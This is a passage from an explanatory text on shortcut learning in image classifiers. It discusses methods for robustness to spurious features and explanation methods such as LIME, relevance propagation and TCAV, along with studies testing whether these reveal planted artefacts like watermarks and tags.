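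EIIL first trains an ordinary model and uses it to infer the environments, on the assumption that this model relies mainly on the spurious feature. The assumption held for the first dataset but failed for the second, and the user could not have detected the failure from the training data.

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information that often accompanies the data, such as the date or place of recording, and derive conditions under which it is enough. A hospital may well have kept the dates of its scans, so the remedy is practical. It works because the dates carry information that the images and diagnoses lack.

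### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, the subject of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), replaces the average loss with the loss of the group on which the model does worst:

minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

In the skin lesion example, the groups would be malignant and benign lesions, each with and without a watermark. The watermark rule misclassifies every malignant lesion without a watermark, so its accuracy in the worst group is 0%. The shape rule is right 90% of the time in all four groups. Training for the worst group therefore favours shape, although the watermark still predicts better on average.

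The result depends on how people group the photographs. If they group them only by clinic, and the watermark predicts better than shape at every clinic, the watermark rule also has the lower error in the worst group. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, which can still reward a spurious correlation.

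Someone has to know about the watermark and record whether each training photograph has it in order to draw the right groups. Lin and colleagues note that such records can be expensive or impossible to obtain, partly because people may not know in advance which spurious features the data contain. The method is useful when people know about a shortcut but can't remove it as easily as they could crop out a watermark.

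### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation. The study used seven collections of images, each from several sources, and trained 45,900 networks, each time leaving out one source and testing on it. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best methods.

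It also beat the best published results on four of the collections, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from network size, since the study used a larger network on two of these collections than most earlier work did. The comparison within the study is fairer because the methods used the same networks and their settings were chosen with equal effort.

Choosing the settings is a difficulty in itself. Every method has some, such as λ, and someone has to decide which trained version to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examine three ways of choosing:

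1. Take the version with the best score on held-out examples from the training sources, which assumes that the new source is similar to them.
2. Leave out each training source in turn and take the settings that do best on average on the source left out, which assumes that the new source differs from the training sources roughly as they differ from one another.
3. Take the version with the best score on examples from the new source, which requires labels from there. They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

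A model trained with a method for avoiding shortcuts can still rely on them if the user chooses the settings that score highest on data like the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose these settings.

The later paper *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports similar results on the same benchmark for coloured digits whose colours are reversed in the test. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, invariant risk minimisation 21.5% and group distributionally robust optimisation 21.2%. None of eleven other established methods exceeded 27.6%. The paper's new method reached 59.9%, but this is its inventors' result on an artificial dataset. Lin and colleagues report a much higher score for invariant risk minimisation, 66.4%, on similar pictures. Differences in how the two groups chose their settings could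 explain a gap this large.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to use a model usually has plenty of its own scans but few confirmed diagnoses for them. It cannot estimate the model's accuracy from the scans alone without making assumptions about the new data. For a yes-or-no question, if one set of labels makes the model 90% accurate, the opposite labels make it 10% accurate on the same scans. Ahuja and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that no training method can guarantee an error rate below 100% if future environments can be of any kind.

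Nobody expects a hospital to reverse its diagnoses, but more ordinary changes cause the same problem. Suppose a third clinic sends thousands of unlabelled lesion photographs, half of them of malignant lesions, and the shape and the watermark indicate the same class in 70% of them. As before, the two features err independently and equally often in both classes. If shape is right with probability s and the watermark with probability w, they agree with probability

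s × w + (1 − s) × (1 − w)

If shape is still right 90% of the time, setting this to 70% gives w = 75%. If lesions look different at this clinic and shape is right only 70% of the time, the same equation gives w = 100%. The photographs would be the same in both cases, so more photographs could not show whether the watermark rule is wrong for a quarter of the patients or for none. Biopsy results for a hundred of those patients would be enough to find out.

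## How do explanation methods show what a model relies on?

The third clinic could also examine the model. A trained model gives an output for every possible photograph, including ones nobody has taken, but its held-out score covers only its outputs for the test photographs. Examining the model could show that it relies on the watermark, but not how often the watermark indicates the correct answer at that clinic.

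### From test scores to explanations

Explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for examining models in this way. The argument for using them has four premises.

1. A held-out score does not identify the features a model relies on.
2. The trained model contains this information, because its design and weights determine how it responds to any change in the input.
3. An explanation method can extract enough of the information in a form that people understand.
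4. Someone who knows the field can judge whether the features are relevant.

If all four hold, people can find shortcuts that a score conceals, and should look for them before relying on the model.

Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Grégoire Montavon, who have often worked together in Berlin, are prominent advocates of this argument. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) accept that one could in theory work out a model's strategy by observing its answers, but argue that the input can vary in too many ways to test them all. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of tissue images with artefacts unrelated to the diagnosis, where an explanation could expose a model's reliance on the artefacts before the model harms a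 patient.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when they cannot state a problem completely. They distinguish this from uncertainty that can be calculated, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. By contrast, a medical system designed only to control cholesterol ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment, and its score does not reflect this omission. They think a system does not need an explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they can trust it.

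In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guest article for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Samek writes that developers judged models by performance for years, until explanation methods revealed that some high-scoring models relied on shortcuts. This is a reply to the common objection that good testing should be enough for AI because people take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. It is a good reply to anyone who relies on held-out scores. But a drug trial is a stronger test than a held-out score because researchers intervene, giving the drug to some patients and not to others, and Samek's reply doesn't show that stress tests would have missed the shortcuts.

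The fourth premise also has a limit. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows what a decision should depend on, explaining a trusted model may teach people something new about the field. But a surprising feature, like the radiologist's faint texture near the edge of the lung, could also be a shortcut.

### LIME: a simple model of one prediction

Many explanation methods produce attributions, which score each part of an input by its contribution to one output. The simplest is occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how much the output falls. But if either of two cues is enough to produce the same output, covering one at a time changes nothing, and both score zero.

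*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME hides several parts of the input at once. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any type of model.

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Record the model's output for each copy.
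4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible, using only a few patches.

Write f(z) for the model's output on copy z, g(z) for the linear model's prediction and π(z) for the weight. LIME chooses g to minimise the sum over all copies of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that showing the patch tends to raise the output.

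Suppose a lesion classifier gives a high probability of cancer if it detects either a suspicious lesion or a watermark. The photograph has two patches, one for each. (The figures are invented.)

| Lesion | Watermark | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 |
| hidden | visible | 0.9 |
| visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 |

Occlusion gives both patches a score of zero. If all four copies have equal weight, LIME gives each patch 0.4, which correctly indicates that both matter. If the copies are instead weighted by their resemblance to the original, at 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the copy with both patches hidden counts least and both scores fall to 0.16, though the model hasn't changed. The user's definition of resemblance therefore affects the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that fitting a LIME explanation involves several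 sources of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction used (at most ten). On average, LIME identified over 90% of these features. They also describe cases LIME can't handle. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of visible patches will explain why, because the tone is in all of them. And if the model's output depends on complicated combinations of patches, a linear model may not fit it well even for images close to the original.

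### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses the network's internal values. It starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, usually the value of unit i times the weight of the connection. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i receives

Rᵢ = sum over all j of (zᵢⱼ / total contribution to j) × Rⱼ

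Under the conservation rule, each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the network's output.

Take a network with two inputs, s for the shape of a lesion and w for the watermark, both equal to 1. It has two intermediate units:

a = s + 3w = 4

b = s + w = 2

The output is 2a + b = 10. LRP then divides the 10 as follows.

| Unit | Relevance | Passed to shape | Passed to watermark |
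|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Unit a contributed 8 of the 10. Since 3 of its 4 came from the watermark, the watermark gets three quarters of that 8. In total, the watermark accounts for 7 and the shape for 3. Substituting the formulas for a and b confirms this, since the output becomes 3s + 7w.

Conservation does not guarantee that the shares are right, because other divisions also add up to 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several versions of the rule, including a "flat" one that divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs, which would give shape and watermark 5 each in the example. The researchers used the flat rule only in the lowest layers, for instance to spread the relevance of an image patch over its pixels, which made the heat maps coarser.

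An older alternative is the input gradient, which Teney and colleagues used to make their models differ. It measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is different from how much each input contributed to the output. When Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network playing the video game Breakout, LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the output most. The gradient can also be very noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues describe a video of a weightlifter for which the gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the network's prediction did. Some methods reduce the noise by averaging gradients over many slightly altered inputs.

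### Counterfactuals, concepts and circuits

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would reverse the prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Software finds such a change by searching for the input closest to the original that gets the opposite prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using these explanations to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

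A counterfactual, unlike a LIME score, is an exact fact about the model, since anyone can enter the altered input and see the answer change. But it is only one of many possible changes, and another might point to a different feature. For images, Samek and colleagues point out that a change no person can see can dramatically alter a network's output, so the closest image with the opposite answer may look identical to the original. A useful search has to be limited to realistic images, which requires another model to determine what is realistic.

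Pixel attributions show which parts of an image affected a model's output, but not which property of those parts mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept a person can name affects the output. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a model recognises a doctor. The user collects pictures of women and a set of other pictures, then records the network's internal values for both sets at a chosen layer. The direction that best separates the two sets of values is the concept vector. For each picture of a doctor, the user then calculates whether moving its internal values slightly in that direction would raise the score for "doctor". The result is the share of pictures for which it would.

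Nobody has to choose the concepts before training, so a hospital could test whether a finished X-ray model relies on text in the image. The hospital would still have to think of testing for text and collect examples of it.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside the network. They look for features, which are units or combinations of units that respond to something recognisable, and circuits, which are groups of connected units that perform a function together. To find what a unit responds to, they can search for the input that makes its value as large as possible, a method called activation maximisation. They can then switch the unit off and observe how the network's answers change. This work is difficult partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

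Samek's article describes a newer method, SemanticLens, that tries to identify the function of every unit in a network. Software could then check, for example, whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, the checklist doctors use to assess a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice a shortcut, using a deliberately bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The classifier was a logistic regression whose inputs came from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

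The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The classifier misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky with snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

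| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and nearly half the students had thought of the background without any explanation. Because the experiment included no good classifier, it can't show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

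Another of their experiments did include a better classifier. A program trained to sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second version after removing many such words and tested both versions on 1,638 pages from religious and atheist websites.

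| Version | Held-out messages | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse version had the higher held-out score. People recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better version after comparing explanations of six messages. Simple explanations that listed the words whose removal reversed the prediction also worked well, though not as well as LIME.

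In a further test, other recruits looked at explanations and marked words to delete before the program was retrained. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the program was more accurate on the websites, which none of the recruits had seen. The shortcut here came from a real dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed it even after examining many of a classifier's mistakes on these messages. But the researchers already knew about the shortcut when they designed their tests, and most people can tell which words are relevant to religion.

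### A tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models trained to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a well-known collection of photographs. One was a deep neural network, pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. On horses their scores were almost the same, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (This measure is higher the more consistently a model ranks pictures of horses above the rest.)

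LRP heat maps showed that the two models used different parts of the pictures. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then tested this by changing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits show, without relying on the heat maps, that the tag affected the Fisher vector classifier's output.

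Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps with equal care, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It calculates a heat map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones together. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the method produced four groups:

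- the horse and rider
- a source tag on upright pictures
- a source tag on wide pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

The researchers had already found the tag from individual maps, so finding it again was mainly a test of SpRAy. However, SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected heat maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output.

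Grouping the maps reduces how many a person has to inspect, but someone still has to decide which groups show shortcuts, as with the ranked properties of the lemon photographs. Hurdles, for example, are a shortcut because they appear in many pictures of horses but are not part of the animal.

### Explaining models without labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied explanation methods to models that had learned without labels for the task. One was PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model that turns medical images into lists of numbers that other models can use as features. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the NIH with 535 from an online COVID-19 collection and trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's features to detect COVID-19.

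The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified all the NIH images correctly, but on the online collection its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

To find the cause of the false alarms, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP. When a model represents two images as similar, BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. In the pairs of COVID-19 images they show, much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. If the online collection's images of patients with and without the disease both had text, the text would not help the classifier tell the two groups apart, which could explain the false alarms.

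Scoring the two sources separately would also have revealed the high error rate, but BiLRP doesn't require a record of each image's source or a particular diagnostic task, and it also pointed to a possible cause. The evidence for that cause in PubMedCLIP is mainly the explanation itself, whereas the researchers tested their explanations for ordinary photographs by changing the data. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general image model, relied on a logo when comparing pictures of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every truck picture reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

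They also examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones, and reports a defect if the pixels differ too much. LRP showed that most of the score came from the defects, but some came from irrelevant background. The researchers divided the contributions between coarse and fine patterns and found that the background's share came mostly from very fine detail.

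This suggested that the detector might fail if the fine detail changed. To test this, the researchers shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out such detail. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the image quality had improved. The defects were still visible, but without the fine detail every photograph scored lower, and many defective products fell below the threshold. The explanation led the researchers to a test they might not otherwise have thought of.

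Explanations can also guide repairs. Kauffmann and colleagues tried removing the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Repairing the pretrained model this way could help many classifiers built on it, without retraining each one.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin accepts that people need to know what a model relies on, but rejects explaining a black box afterwards when the stakes are high. She recommends models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules or scores calculated by adding a few points. She mainly objects that explanations can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

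Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A model fitted to the scores could then reproduce them from race even though COMPAS never used it.

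This objection is strongest against methods that build a substitute model, such as LIME. It doesn't apply in the same way to occlusion scores and counterfactuals, which are accurate records of what happened when someone changed the input. Rudin criticizes heat maps for leaving out too much. In one of her examples, the map of evidence that a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. A user who sees only the map for the right answer may think the answer rests on good evidence.

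As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a complete model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS chose the rules from data, and on records from one Florida county they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Simple rules also lead to fewer mistakes in use. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 items wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

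Rudin argues that many problems probably have an accurate model that is simple enough to read. When many different models are almost equally accurate, which she calls a large Rashomon set, at least one of them is likely to be that simple. D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification and worry that the score can't identify the right model. Rudin sees it as a chance to choose a readable model without losing accuracy. Her argument gives a reason to look for such a model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

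The main counterargument concerns images and text. Samek and colleagues defend explaining whichever model performs best, since linear models and small networks may not do a task well. Before Rudin's paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly noted that a model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was adapted from, but the user still has to work out why it rates two heads as similar. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that shares Rudin's view of high-stakes decisions, lists as an open challenge making the internal features of neural networks separately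 understandable.

It's also unclear what counts as interpretable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) observed that the term had no agreed meaning, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. Rudin doesn't expect a single definition, because different fields need different kinds of model. A model's type is not enough to make it interpretable. The classifier of wolves and huskies was a logistic regression, which people usually count as interpretable, but nobody could have discovered its reliance on snow by reading its weights, because its inputs were unnamed values from inside a neural network. A hospital that trains a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's features has the same problem.

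## Do explanations reveal a wrong feature that nobody suspected?

The aeroplane classifier's use of padded margins shows that an explanation can expose a shortcut the classifier's builders had missed. But we can't learn from such successes how often explanations miss a shortcut or indicate one that isn't there. To measure that, researchers need models with known flaws, so they train models with planted shortcuts and test the explanations on them.

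### People who don't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three artefacts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check what a model had learned, they added the artefact to images the model had put in other classes. They called a model flawed if this moved more than 85% of the images into the artefact's class, and normal if it moved less than 10% for every artefact and class.

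They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, from which the models estimated bone age.

| Heat maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
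| Normal model on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Flawed model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the flawed model's heat maps do highlight the tag, which is encouraging for someone who already suspects it. But the second row shows that the normal model's maps highlight the tag nearly as much, although that model doesn't rely on it. The plain gradient did even worse on the dog photographs, where the normal model's maps resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than the flawed model's did (0.71).

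The third row covers someone who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a person would see no sign of a problem in the maps. The figures don't quite establish this, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. However, a real user has only one model and no normal one to compare it with. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and every heat map method did poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there.

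They also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It didn't detect the blur, and the scores for other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong.

In the second half of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

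| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, no group's median rating fell below 3, which the researchers count as a failure. That is fair if the aim is to keep a bad model out of use. But the explanations helped somewhat. Even without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same.

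### Signs that only a classifier can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people manage to use. They first criticised the similarity measures, which scored heat maps of pure noise between 0.965 and 0.996, close to the scores for ideal heat maps, so a reader couldn't use them to tell a useless method from a perfect one.

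Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they trained 200 models to recognise shapes in simple computer-generated pictures. Half of the models relied on the artefact and half didn't. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 50%.

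| Artefact | Heat maps, flat shapes | Heat maps, 3D shapes | Influential training images, flat shapes | Influential training images, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% | 89% | 68% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% | 88% | 87% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 98.7% | 80% | 70% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when given heat maps of pictures that contained no artefact and belonged to a class that had never had one. A person looking at those maps would see nothing odd. The planted correlation had evidently changed how the models processed unrelated pictures too.

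The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues tested what people notice, while Cardozo and colleagues tested what a classifier can detect after training on explanations from 140 models, each labelled as flawed or not. The artefact in the second test wasn't really unknown, because the training models all had the same artefact as the test models. A hospital that wants to check its X-ray classifier has no collection of models known to share its flaw, and could make one only if it already knew what to look for. The result would be useful in practice if a classifier trained on some artefacts could recognise reliance on others.

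### Inputs that help without predicting

A further difficulty is that a model can have good reason to use an input that carries no information about the label. Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity y from two measurements, where

y = z

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Here z is the signal and d is a disturbance unrelated to it, both with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a lesion in a photograph, which depends on both the lesion and the lamp, and x₂ could be the brightness of a white card next to it, which depends only on the lamp.

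| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 |
| Best use of x₂ alone | 1 |
| Best use of x₁ alone, x₁/2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

By itself, x₂ is useless because the lamp's brightness carries no information about the lesion. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the disturbance and leaves exactly z. The best model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

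Attribution methods also give x₂ a large score. If z = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and relevance propagation divides the output of 1 into +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Shuffling x₂ among the examples would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 2, which is worse than always predicting 0, so a shuffling test also marks x₂ as important.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues have argued since 2014 that this makes such scores misleading. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which Haufe co-wrote, summarises the argument. People usually infer that a highlighted feature is related to the label. Haufe's group therefore holds that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and popular methods break this rule whenever there is a suppressor. The usual check on explanations doesn't catch the problem, because it removes or randomises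 the highlighted features and counts a bigger loss of accuracy as a better explanation, so methods score better for highlighting suppressors.

However, the model does use x₂, and the attribution correctly shows this. A user may need to know it, because if someone at another clinic replaces the white card with a grey one that lowers x₂ by 5, every prediction will be too high by 5. Haufe's rule would hide this dependence. The rule can also exclude relevant features. Suppose a label is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the label, so the rule would exclude both, even though together they determine the label.

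An attribution can show that a model depends on x₂, but not whether the model uses x₂ as evidence for the label or subtracts it as noise. Only the first use would be a shortcut. Clark and colleagues point out that if a model uses a watermark only to remove its effect from the picture, "correcting" the model would be unnecessary and might make it worse. Once someone has identified the watermark, they can usually settle the matter by counting how often it appears in each class. This is much harder when nobody has identified the feature.

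### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues then tested whether attributions depend at all on what a model has learned about a feature. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark of a logo and some text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it could not help tell cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 networks, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUC on held-out photographs.

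| Watermark in training | Test: tied to class | Test: balanced | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row confirms that networks trained with the tied watermark relied on it. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, while the networks trained on balanced data did equally well on all three tests. An explanation method that detects shortcuts should therefore give very different results for the two groups.

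The researchers applied five attribution methods to every test photograph, with and without the watermark. Two were versions of relevance propagation, including the settings used in the study that found the source tag on horse pictures. They took the absolute value of each pixel's score and calculated

relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

A value of 1 means that the method gives these pixels no extra weight. The value was about 1 for all the networks in photographs without the watermark. With the watermark it was about 2, whether the network had learned to use it as a sign of a dog, had learned that it meant nothing, or had been trained without it.

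To compare the influences, they calculated R², the share of the variation in relative importance that each factor explains. The table covers the networks trained on tied or balanced watermarks.

| Method | Explained by whether the photograph has a watermark | Explained by whether training tied it to class |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
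| Relevance propagation, ε version | 70% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ version | 67% | 3% |

With all three groups of networks included, the watermark's presence still explained 45% to 67%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no information about any network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture.

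They also swapped the coding of light and dark, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present, as did Integrated Gradients for two of the three groups of networks. This is probably because these methods in effect multiply by the pixel's value, so a pixel coded as 0 gets a score of 0 however much the network depends on it. Deconvolution and the αβ version still gave the watermark more importance, so the two versions of relevance propagation gave opposite results.

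A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures instead of adding a logo. Networks learned to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, and one version of the collection had half the animals darkened and half the vehicles lightened. The AUC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, so they had relied heavily on brightness. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave brightness extra importance in altered pictures only for the networks that had learned to use it, as a user would want.

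### How far the watermark result goes

The contrast between 70% and 3% somewhat overstates the case. Both are shares of the total variation across photographs with and without the watermark. The presence of a watermark accounts for most of that variation, and training could not have explained that part. Of the rest, training explains between 5% and 10%, depending on the method. This is still far too little to tell from one heat map which kind of network produced it.

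The use of absolute values matters more. Suppose four watermark pixels all score +1 in one network but score +1, −1, +1 and −1 in another. In the first, the watermark pushes the answer towards "dog", while in the second its effects cancel out. The average absolute value is 1 in both. A network that treats the watermark as a sign of a dog should look more like the first, and one that has learned to disregard it should look more like the second. Many published heat maps show positive and negative scores in different colours, so a careful reader might do better than these results suggest. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance in general rather than for a particular class.

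An explanation can also be correct to highlight a watermark that the network never saw in training. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their answers. The comparison between tied and balanced training is better evidence, because both groups had seen the watermark in training but it affected their accuracy very differently.

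The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers and inputs of 128 by 128 pixels, and the researchers used the methods' default settings. They acknowledge that other designs might give different results, but add that a user who found better results for one design would still have no theory for predicting when they would recur.

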